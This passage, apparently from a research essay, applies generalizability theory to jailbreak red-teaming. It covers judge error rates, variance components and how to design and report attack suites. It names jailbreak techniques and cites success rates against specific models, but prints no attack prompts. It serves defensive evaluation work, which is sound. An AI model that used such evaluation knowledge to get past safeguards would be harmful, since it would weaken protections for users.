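| Model A | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

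For model A, the calculation is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. Model B looks 14 points less safe only because the judge is more likely to mark its responses as successes. Testing more prompts would not remove this false difference. With 10,000 prompts per model, the standard error of each rate would be about half a point, so the difference would look conclusive.

Using a single judge is another case of Brennan's "problem of one", because the judge facet has only one level. If the judge's errors differ between models, the estimate of the variance between models, σ²(m), also includes σ²(mj), where j stands for the judge. Errors that depend on the technique create a false main effect of technique, and errors that depend on the pairing of model and technique create a false interaction. Since these errors are stable, they also raise the generalizability coefficient.

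Error rates that are the same everywhere shrink real differences instead. The observed gap between two models is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. With model B's error rates, TPR − FPR is 0.6, so a true gap of 30 points would appear as 18, and every real variance component would shrink to 36% of its size (0.6 squared).

False positives also accumulate over repeated attempts when a single success is enough. If a judge wrongly marked 1% of responses as successes and its errors were independent, a model that never complies would have a 98% attack success rate after 392 attempts.

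Changing the judge can reverse a published ranking of models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language-model judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

### Errors that depend on the technique

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, studied judge errors in Garak, an open-source program that runs many kinds of attack automatically. They applied 25 attack categories to GPT-5-mini and two other models and collected about 23,000 responses. They compared Garak's own judges, most of which look for fixed phrases or patterns, with a general language-model judge, Grok-4.1. Garak's judges and Grok-4.1 disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. Disagreement ranged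 from 1.3% to 97% across categories.

For the 22 unstable categories, the researchers used a third language model, GPT-5.2, as the reference. Garak's judges agreed with it 72% of the time, and Grok-4.1 agreed 89% of the time. GPT-5.2's own labels matched one author's on 93% of 200 responses. The improvement from 72% to 89% therefore mostly reflects agreement between language models, which could make the same mistakes.

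Garak's judges were still more accurate in four of the 22 categories, so replacing all of them was not the best choice. Uncertainty about the success rates depended mainly on the type of attack and was similar for all three target models. Judging errors that followed this pattern would mostly create false differences between techniques.

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found errors that depended on the pairing as well. They collected human labels for 6,642 responses from four open-weight models, under plain requests and four attacks. An automated judge had marked all of these responses as harmful, but people agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless responses the wrong way round.)

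The researchers tested four other judges on a subset of responses, half harmful and half harmless for each pairing of attack and model. Accuracy was often close to 50%. On plain requests, one judge's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama 3.1-8B to 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

These judges would do better in ordinary use, because the sample leaves out the many clear refusals, which are easy to classify. The human labels also measured willingness to comply, even if the information given was wrong, so a judge with a stricter definition would legitimately disagree with them.

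Repeated sampling, with up to 10,000 attempts per request, benefited most from false positives. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks before correction and the lowest afterwards. Schwinn and colleagues corrected each rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of responses marked harmful that really were harmful. This removes false positives but doesn't add back the successes the judge missed. For model A in the example above, the corrected rate would be 0.38 instead of the true 0.50.

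### When to use several judges

A study should treat the judge as a facet with several levels when the choice of judge is partly arbitrary and the conclusion should hold under other reasonable choices. This applies to the grid of eight techniques, where the variance shares changed greatly between the three judges. A red team can add judges without running new attacks by having them score the same saved responses. In a comparison of models, averaging over nⱼ judges reduces the error variance from the interaction between model and judge to σ²(mj)/nⱼ.

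Averaging makes sense only if the judges apply the same definition of success. A rule that detects refusals and a judge that checks for usable information measure different things, so it seems better to report their results separately. A single judge is enough when the test defines success, as in the password game.

Adding judges cannot remove an error that they all share. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which the judges were nearly unanimous and usually wrong. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% when the other three judges had all misjudged a response. In the Garak study, a majority vote of three language-model judges was 88% accurate, while the best of them alone was 89% accurate.

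### When human labels are needed

Shared errors make human labels necessary whenever the success rate itself matters, for instance for checking a model against a limit. A comparison also needs them if the judge's error rates may differ between the models or techniques. Solving the judge-error formula for α gives a correction:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For model A this is (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60, and for model B it is (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60. Both equal the true rate of 0.50. The error rates must be estimated separately for each model, from labels of that model's responses. Using the average rates for both models (a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.23) would give 0.38 and 0.62, which widens the false gap from 14 points to 23.

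*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides confidence intervals for this correction that include the uncertainty in the estimated error rates. With a judge that is right 80% of the time and 200 human-labeled responses from model A, half of them true successes, the paper's variance formula gives a 95% interval of about ±9 points, even with unlimited automated verdicts. Human labels on 200 randomly chosen responses, without the judge, would give about ±7 points, so using the judge can make the estimate less precise.

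Stanford AIMS Lab describes an alternative called prediction-powered inference. It takes the judge's average verdict over all responses and adds the average difference between the human verdict and the judge's verdict (human minus judge) on a labeled sample. For model A, this gives 0.46 + 0.04 = 0.50. With 200 labels and unlimited judge verdicts, the interval would be about ±6 points, or about ±2.4 points if the judge were right 97% of the time.

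Prediction-powered inference needs labeled responses that are representative of the test. But Lee and colleagues show that the formula-based correction stays valid even if true successes are more common in the labeled sample than in the test, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both. A new technique may well change those error rates, so labels from role play, for example, cannot safely be used to correct a success rate for translation. A red team that compares techniques across models should label a random sample of responses from each pairing of model and technique, including responses that the judge marked as failures.

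## Choosing what a red-team suite must sample

A decision study, or D-study, needs only variance components from an earlier dataset, the coefficient formulas and a list of designs to compare, so it requires no new attacks.

### Predictions from the eight-technique grid

Under the Qwen3 judge, the grid of eight techniques and three small models from Nguyen and colleagues gave components of 0.0317 for the model, 0.0129 for the technique and 0.0319 for the remainder. To predict the coefficient for ranking models, divide the remainder by the number of techniques. With three techniques, the coefficient is

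0.0317 / (0.0317 + 0.0319/3) = 0.75

| Techniques in the suite | Generalizability coefficient | Φ | Smallest difference between two models that the suite can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 50 points |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 29 points |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 17.5 points |

The last column helps check the coefficients. Averaged over the eight techniques, the success rates on Llama 2 and Qwen3-8B differ by 13 points, which is too little to distinguish the two models reliably with this suite. The coefficient of 0.89 is high mainly because Vicuna is much more vulnerable than the other two models.

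Ranking techniques takes more effort. The coefficient is 0.29 with one model, 0.55 with three and 0.80 with ten. By this estimate, researchers need about ten models, rather than the usual three to five, to show that their technique is stronger in general.

These predictions depend on uncertain component estimates. The model component could plausibly be as low as 0.006, in which case eight techniques would give a coefficient of about 0.60 instead of 0.89. The predictions also assume the same 50 requests throughout, so a red team can't use them to decide whether to add techniques or objectives.

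### Three ways to arrange 100 attempts

A D-study needs all seven components to compare techniques with objectives. The following invented values are for a test with an overall success rate of 50%.

| m | t | o | mt | mo | to | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Suppose a red team can make 100 attempts on each model, one for each combination of technique and objective. With ten techniques and ten objectives, the error variance for ranking models is 0.03/10 + 0.01/10 + 0.09/100, or 0.0049. The error variance for estimating a model's absolute success rate also includes 0.03/10 + 0.05/10 + 0.02/100, for a total of 0.0131.

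| Suite | Error variance, ranking | Generalizability coefficient | Error variance, level | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 technique, 100 objectives | 0.0310 | 0.39 | 0.0617 | 0.24 |
| 10 techniques, 10 objectives | 0.0049 | 0.80 | 0.0131 | 0.60 |
| 20 techniques, 5 objectives | 0.0044 | 0.82 | 0.0161 | 0.55 |

The suite with one technique is by far the worst for both purposes, and adding objectives would hardly help. Even with unlimited objectives, its coefficient could not exceed 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.03), or 0.40. Anand found the same kind of ceiling when a single language model judged benchmark answers. On three of four benchmarks, two judges scoring 30 questions gave more reliable results than one judge could with any number. On the fourth, one judge needed 153 questions to match two judges on 30.

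The choice between the other two suites depends on the purpose. Doubling the techniques from ten to twenty halves the error from the model-by-technique interaction, reducing it by 0.0015. Halving the number of objectives doubles the error from the model-by-objective interaction, adding 0.0010. The suite with more techniques and fewer objectives is therefore better for ranking models. It is worse for measuring the level, because differences in difficulty between objectives then also add error, and their contribution rises from 0.005 to 0.010.

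For a fixed number of combinations, the best ratio of techniques to objectives for ranking models is σ²(mt)/σ²(mo). Here that is 3 to 1, or about 17 techniques and 6 objectives. For estimating a model's jailbreak success rate, the best ratio is [σ²(t) + σ²(mt)] / [σ²(o) + σ²(mo)], which is exactly 1 to 1 here. If objectives differ as much as they did in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a team checking a model against an agreed limit will need many objectives.

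Repeating the same attempts is usually a poor use of money. If chance accounts for 0.06 of the remainder and the three-way interaction for 0.03, running the ten-by-ten suite twice would raise the coefficient from 0.80 to 0.81. Using the extra 100 attempts to test ten more techniques would raise it to 0.87.

Messing reached similar conclusions from real data. On 141 responses to prompts from MLCommons' general safety benchmark, using three judges and three wordings of the judging instructions would cut the standard error by 49%, but would take nine times as many judgments as one judge and one wording. Adding two more wordings and running each combination eight times would cut it by only 5% more and take 120 times as many judgments as the original setup. On the MMLU knowledge test, a plan that spent two-thirds of its budget on repeats had 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan based on a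 D-study.

### When techniques cost more than objectives

Adding an objective to a suite usually means adding a line to a list, whereas someone has to implement and check each new technique. Suppose setting up a technique takes as much work as ten attempts, and the team can do the equivalent of 300 attempts' work in total. The components are the same as before.

| Techniques | Objectives | Generalizability coefficient | Φ |
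|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 15 | 10 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.55 |

The suite with twenty techniques is no longer the best for either purpose, because setup uses two-thirds of its budget. Ten techniques with twenty objectives look like the best compromise, since they are nearly as good as fifteen techniques for ranking and better for estimating the level.

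Jailbreak techniques may be getting easier to set up. Fang and colleagues' AI agents took 28 minutes on average to turn a paper into a working attack. But the computation needed to run a technique still varies enormously. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, the nested story needed one response per objective, while the genetic search ran for 100 steps with 256 candidate prompts in each.

Keeping only the techniques that need few resources can distort comparisons between models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which appears to describe the same tests as Franco's paper, reports results for persuasion separately. Persuasion succeeded in 7.63% of attempts on Fable 5.1, nearly as often as a full tree search, but in only 3.00% on Opus 4.8 and 0.42% on Fable 5. With persuasion alone, Fable 5.1 would look about 2.5 times as vulnerable as Opus 4.8, compared with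 about 1.4 times with both persuasion and tree search.

A better way to save money is to run the expensive techniques on a random subset of the objectives, using the same subset for every model. REML can then estimate the variance components, as long as the team draws the subset before seeing any results.

### A generalizability study of safety scores

In the closest real example, *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras tested six leading models from early 2026 on ordinary benchmarks of social bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which gave 60,112 scored responses.

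The coefficient of 0.251 comes from five of the models, because Gemini 3 Pro had no valid sycophancy results. Gringras calculated the coefficient's 95% interval by repeatedly resampling the models.

The interaction between model and benchmark accounts for 58.8% of the random variance. The random variance apparently includes only the terms that involve the model, since benchmarks also differ greatly in average score. In a separate breakdown of individual responses, differences between benchmarks explain 15.1% of the variation, the interaction between benchmark and model explains 1.9%, and the scaffold alone explains 0.5%.

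Gringras projects that eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks would raise the coefficient to 0.51. Most of the improvement must come from the extra benchmarks, because only they reduce the largest source of error. Even if adding benchmarks reduced every part of the error, a suite with four scaffolds would need about 48 benchmarks to reach 0.80.

| Analysis | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
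| Main analysis, five models | 0.25 | 0.00 to 0.88 |
| Without the sycophancy benchmark | 0.58 | 0.00 to 0.87 |
| Before any data exclusions | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.75 |
| REML with all six models | 0.37 | 0.00 to 0.89 |

The estimate depends heavily on which data it includes. The sycophancy benchmark affects it so much partly because the models responded to the scaffolds in opposite ways. Under a scaffold that splits each question among several calls, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower on that benchmark and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher.

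Testing more models would narrow these intervals but would not make the composite score more dependable. A more dependable score would require more benchmarks, or benchmarks whose model rankings agree more closely.

A jailbreak suite might do better than these four benchmarks, which measure quite different things, because its techniques are all meant to get past the same refusals. The estimates from Nguyen and colleagues' grid give a coefficient of 0.80 for four techniques, but they are just as uncertain.

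### The MLCommons suite

Maple and colleagues plan to use variance estimates from the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark to decide what to sample more widely in its next version. For example, human labels varied more with the model that wrote the response than with the person who labeled it, so the next set of labels should cover more models. They also plan to enlarge the set of 24 requests per hazard, because it is the smallest sample in the benchmark.

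The error from each factor depends on its variance component as well as its sample size, so the smallest sample isn't always the largest source of error. With the invented components above, the error in ranking models under attack would be 0.03/11, or 0.0027, from the eleven techniques and 0.01/264, or 0.00004, from the 264 objectives. More requests would mainly make the rates for single hazards more precise. For instance, the 1.56% rate of unsafe responses to plain requests about violent crimes comes from three responses out of 192.

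The benchmark tests the most downloaded models from one provider's catalog, with at most one per developer in each size class. This helps its results generalize, because no single developer can dominate the average. The choice of attacks is less neutral, because the team tried various settings for each one on about 15 separate prompts and three models, then kept those with the highest success rates. The results therefore describe well-tuned versions of each attack. One of the three tuning models, a small Qwen model, was also among the eight tested, which may have made it look less resistant than it is.

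A model's grade depends on the ratio of its unsafe-response rate to that of a reference model, which is the second-best of the three smaller models on plain requests. A ratio of 0.5 or less is graded "very good", and a ratio of 3 or more is graded "poor".

Using a ratio makes sense because attacks differ in strength. Role play and templates drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time and structured formats 32.8%, while four other categories were between 12.0% and 14.9%. A suite with more role play would raise every model's rate, and a ratio removes much of that shared change. But any peculiarity of the reference model affects every other model's grade. If it were unusually weak to one of the eleven attacks, for example, all the other models would look better. Averaging several reference models would reduce this problem.

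The success rates are hard to interpret because the automated judge's error rate on the benchmark is unknown. In a set of human-labeled responses, the judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. That rate can't apply to the benchmark as a whole, where the judge flagged only 18.65% of all responses under attack. The labeled set was probably harder to judge. Correcting the published rates would require human labels for a random sample of the benchmark's own responses.

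### Attackers need only one success

An attacker needs only one technique that works, and an average success rate can hide it. In Fang and colleagues' tests, half of the 30 attacks never succeeded on GPT-OSS-120B, but one succeeded 82% of the time and another 51%. The average success rate was 20 points lower on that model than on GPT-5.1, but the highest rate for any single attack was only 12 points lower.

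A red team can instead score each model on its maximum, the success rate of the technique that works best against it. The maximum is closer to what a determined attacker could achieve, but it depends more on which techniques the suite includes. If a team chose ten of the 30 attacks at random, it would include the strongest one, which succeeded 82% of the time, in only a third of cases. In 44% of cases it would miss the two strongest attacks and report a maximum below 51%.

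Nguyen and colleagues' grid allows an exact comparison of the two scores because its eight techniques form only 56 possible suites of three. The table shows how each model's score varies across all 56 suites, under the Qwen3 judge.

| | Mean of three techniques: average (standard deviation) | Maximum of three techniques: average (standard deviation) | Maximum of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 10% (5) | 21% (9) | 30% |
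| Vicuna-7B | 47% (13) | 73% (23) | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23% (9) | 42% (10) | 50% |

The maximum is the less dependable score for every model, especially Vicuna. It also rises with the number of techniques in the suite. The maximum over three techniques is on average 8 to 27 points below the maximum over eight, so maxima from suites of different sizes aren't comparable.

The effect on ranking is smaller. Differences between models account for about 79% of the variance in mean scores and about 75% of the variance in maximum scores. The maximum has more error but also spreads the models further apart. Ranking models by the mean of three techniques gives a different order from the full grid in one of the 56 suites, and ranking by the maximum does so in six. Those six suites all include the nested story and none of the three techniques that work best on Vicuna.

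Luck also inflates the highest observed success rate. If ten techniques each have a true success rate of 20% and the team tests them on 50 objectives, the highest of the ten observed rates will average about 29%, assuming that chance affects each technique independently. To avoid this bias, the team can pick the technique with the highest success rate on half of the objectives and measure its success rate on the other half.

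The highest success rate of any single technique still covers only an attacker who uses that technique for every objective. An attacker who switches techniques between objectives can do better. In tests by Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, even switching between settings of a single technique raised the success rate 18 to 33 points above that of the best setting.

Another option is to measure how much a successful jailbreak costs, which puts techniques with different budgets on one scale. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The figure is only an upper limit on an attacker's cost, because someone may later find a cheaper technique. A maximum success rate has the same limitation, since a new technique may exceed it.

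It seems best to report both the average and the maximum. The average is better for checking whether a new version of a model is more resistant overall. The maximum is more relevant to a release decision, provided the report also gives the number of techniques and how many times each was tried.

### Choosing prompts as the test goes on

A team that already has a large stock of prompts can also save money by letting a model's earlier responses determine which prompt comes next. Spagliardi and colleagues tried this on six safety benchmarks, using item response theory. They give each model a safety level θ, and each prompt a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The probability of a safe response is

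P = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)])

After each response, the method updates its estimate of θ and picks the unused prompt that provides the most information, a²P(1 − P). A prompt with a discrimination of 2 and a 50% chance of a safe response provides 1.0 units of information. A prompt with a discrimination of 1 and a 95% chance provides about 0.05, so it would take about 21 such prompts to learn as much.

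The researchers estimated a and b from some of the models, tested the method on ten others, and repeated this with many random splits. They counted how many prompts the method needed for its ranking of the ten models to have a rank correlation of at least 0.90 with the full benchmark's ranking.

| Benchmark | Prompts in full | Prompts needed with adaptive selection | Correlation with the same number of random prompts |
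|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP, biology | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | not reached with 3,000 | 0.97 |

The savings are large, but some come from the benchmarks being longer than necessary. On AIR-Bench, random selection caught up with adaptive selection at about 50 prompts, still less than 1% of the total. Random selection did as well as adaptive selection on HarmBench, and on SafetyBench it reached 0.90 with about 556 prompts, while adaptive selection reached 0.82 with 3,000. Adaptive selection tends to help most when a few prompts separate models much more sharply than the rest, though this did not predict every result.

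Spagliardi and colleagues also used the item estimates to choose fixed subsets of prompts. One method cut the number of prompts by 80% to 92% on most of the benchmarks where the approach worked, and by 99.8% on AIR-Bench. A fixed subset seems more suitable for a red team because every model faces the same prompts and the team can still estimate variance components.

Both approaches assume that a single trait determines how safely a model responds, which conflicts with the large interactions between model and technique in jailbreak data. Selecting prompts only for how informative they are could also draw most of them from one or two techniques. Choosing prompts separately within each technique would prevent that. The estimates for each prompt depend on the models used to make them and may not hold for later models. Techniques that write a new prompt for every target have no fixed prompts to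 choose from.

The method is also designed to rank models, not to estimate how often attacks succeed. Prompts chosen because they separate models well are not a fair sample of the requests in a usage policy, and the success rate on them can be far from the rate on the full set. The method first requires estimating the item values from the results of many models (29 to 82 in this study), so it is worthwhile only for a benchmark that people will use repeatedly.

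### A sampling and reporting procedure

1. Write down the claim before choosing any prompts. State whether the suite will rank models, rank techniques or measure a success rate. Then state which techniques, objectives, models and judges the result should apply to, and treat a facet as fixed if the claim covers only the tested cases.

2. Run a pilot in which every technique meets every objective on every model. Five models, ten techniques (with the plain request as one of them) and 20 objectives take 1,000 attempts. A pilot of this size gives the mean square for the model-by-technique interaction a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 1.7 times the estimate. Repeat a random part of the grid to measure chance, and have several judges score the saved responses. Messing found that a small pilot gave broadly the same advice about design as a run eight times as large.

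3. Estimate the components, then compare designs that the budget allows, using real costs for setup, attempts and human labels. Recalculate with the largest and smallest plausible values of the main interactions. If the preferred design changes, choose one that does reasonably well in every case.

4. Draw objectives at random within each category of the usage policy. Choose techniques from as many different mechanisms as possible, and prefer models from different developers if the claim is about techniques. Give every technique the same number of tries, or report the results at several budgets.

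5. Set aside a few recent techniques and leave them out of the analysis at first. If the ranking of models under the older techniques doesn't hold for the newer ones, the coefficient for random techniques is too optimistic.

6. Have people label a random sample of responses from each pairing of model and technique.

7. Publish the success rate for each pairing, the variance components with their intervals, and the smallest difference between models that the suite can detect. Give one coefficient that treats techniques as random and another that treats them as fixed. Add each model's maximum, measured on objectives that played no part in choosing the strongest technique. A team that withholds the pairings for security reasons, as MLCommons does, can still publish the components, which don't reveal which attack works on which model.
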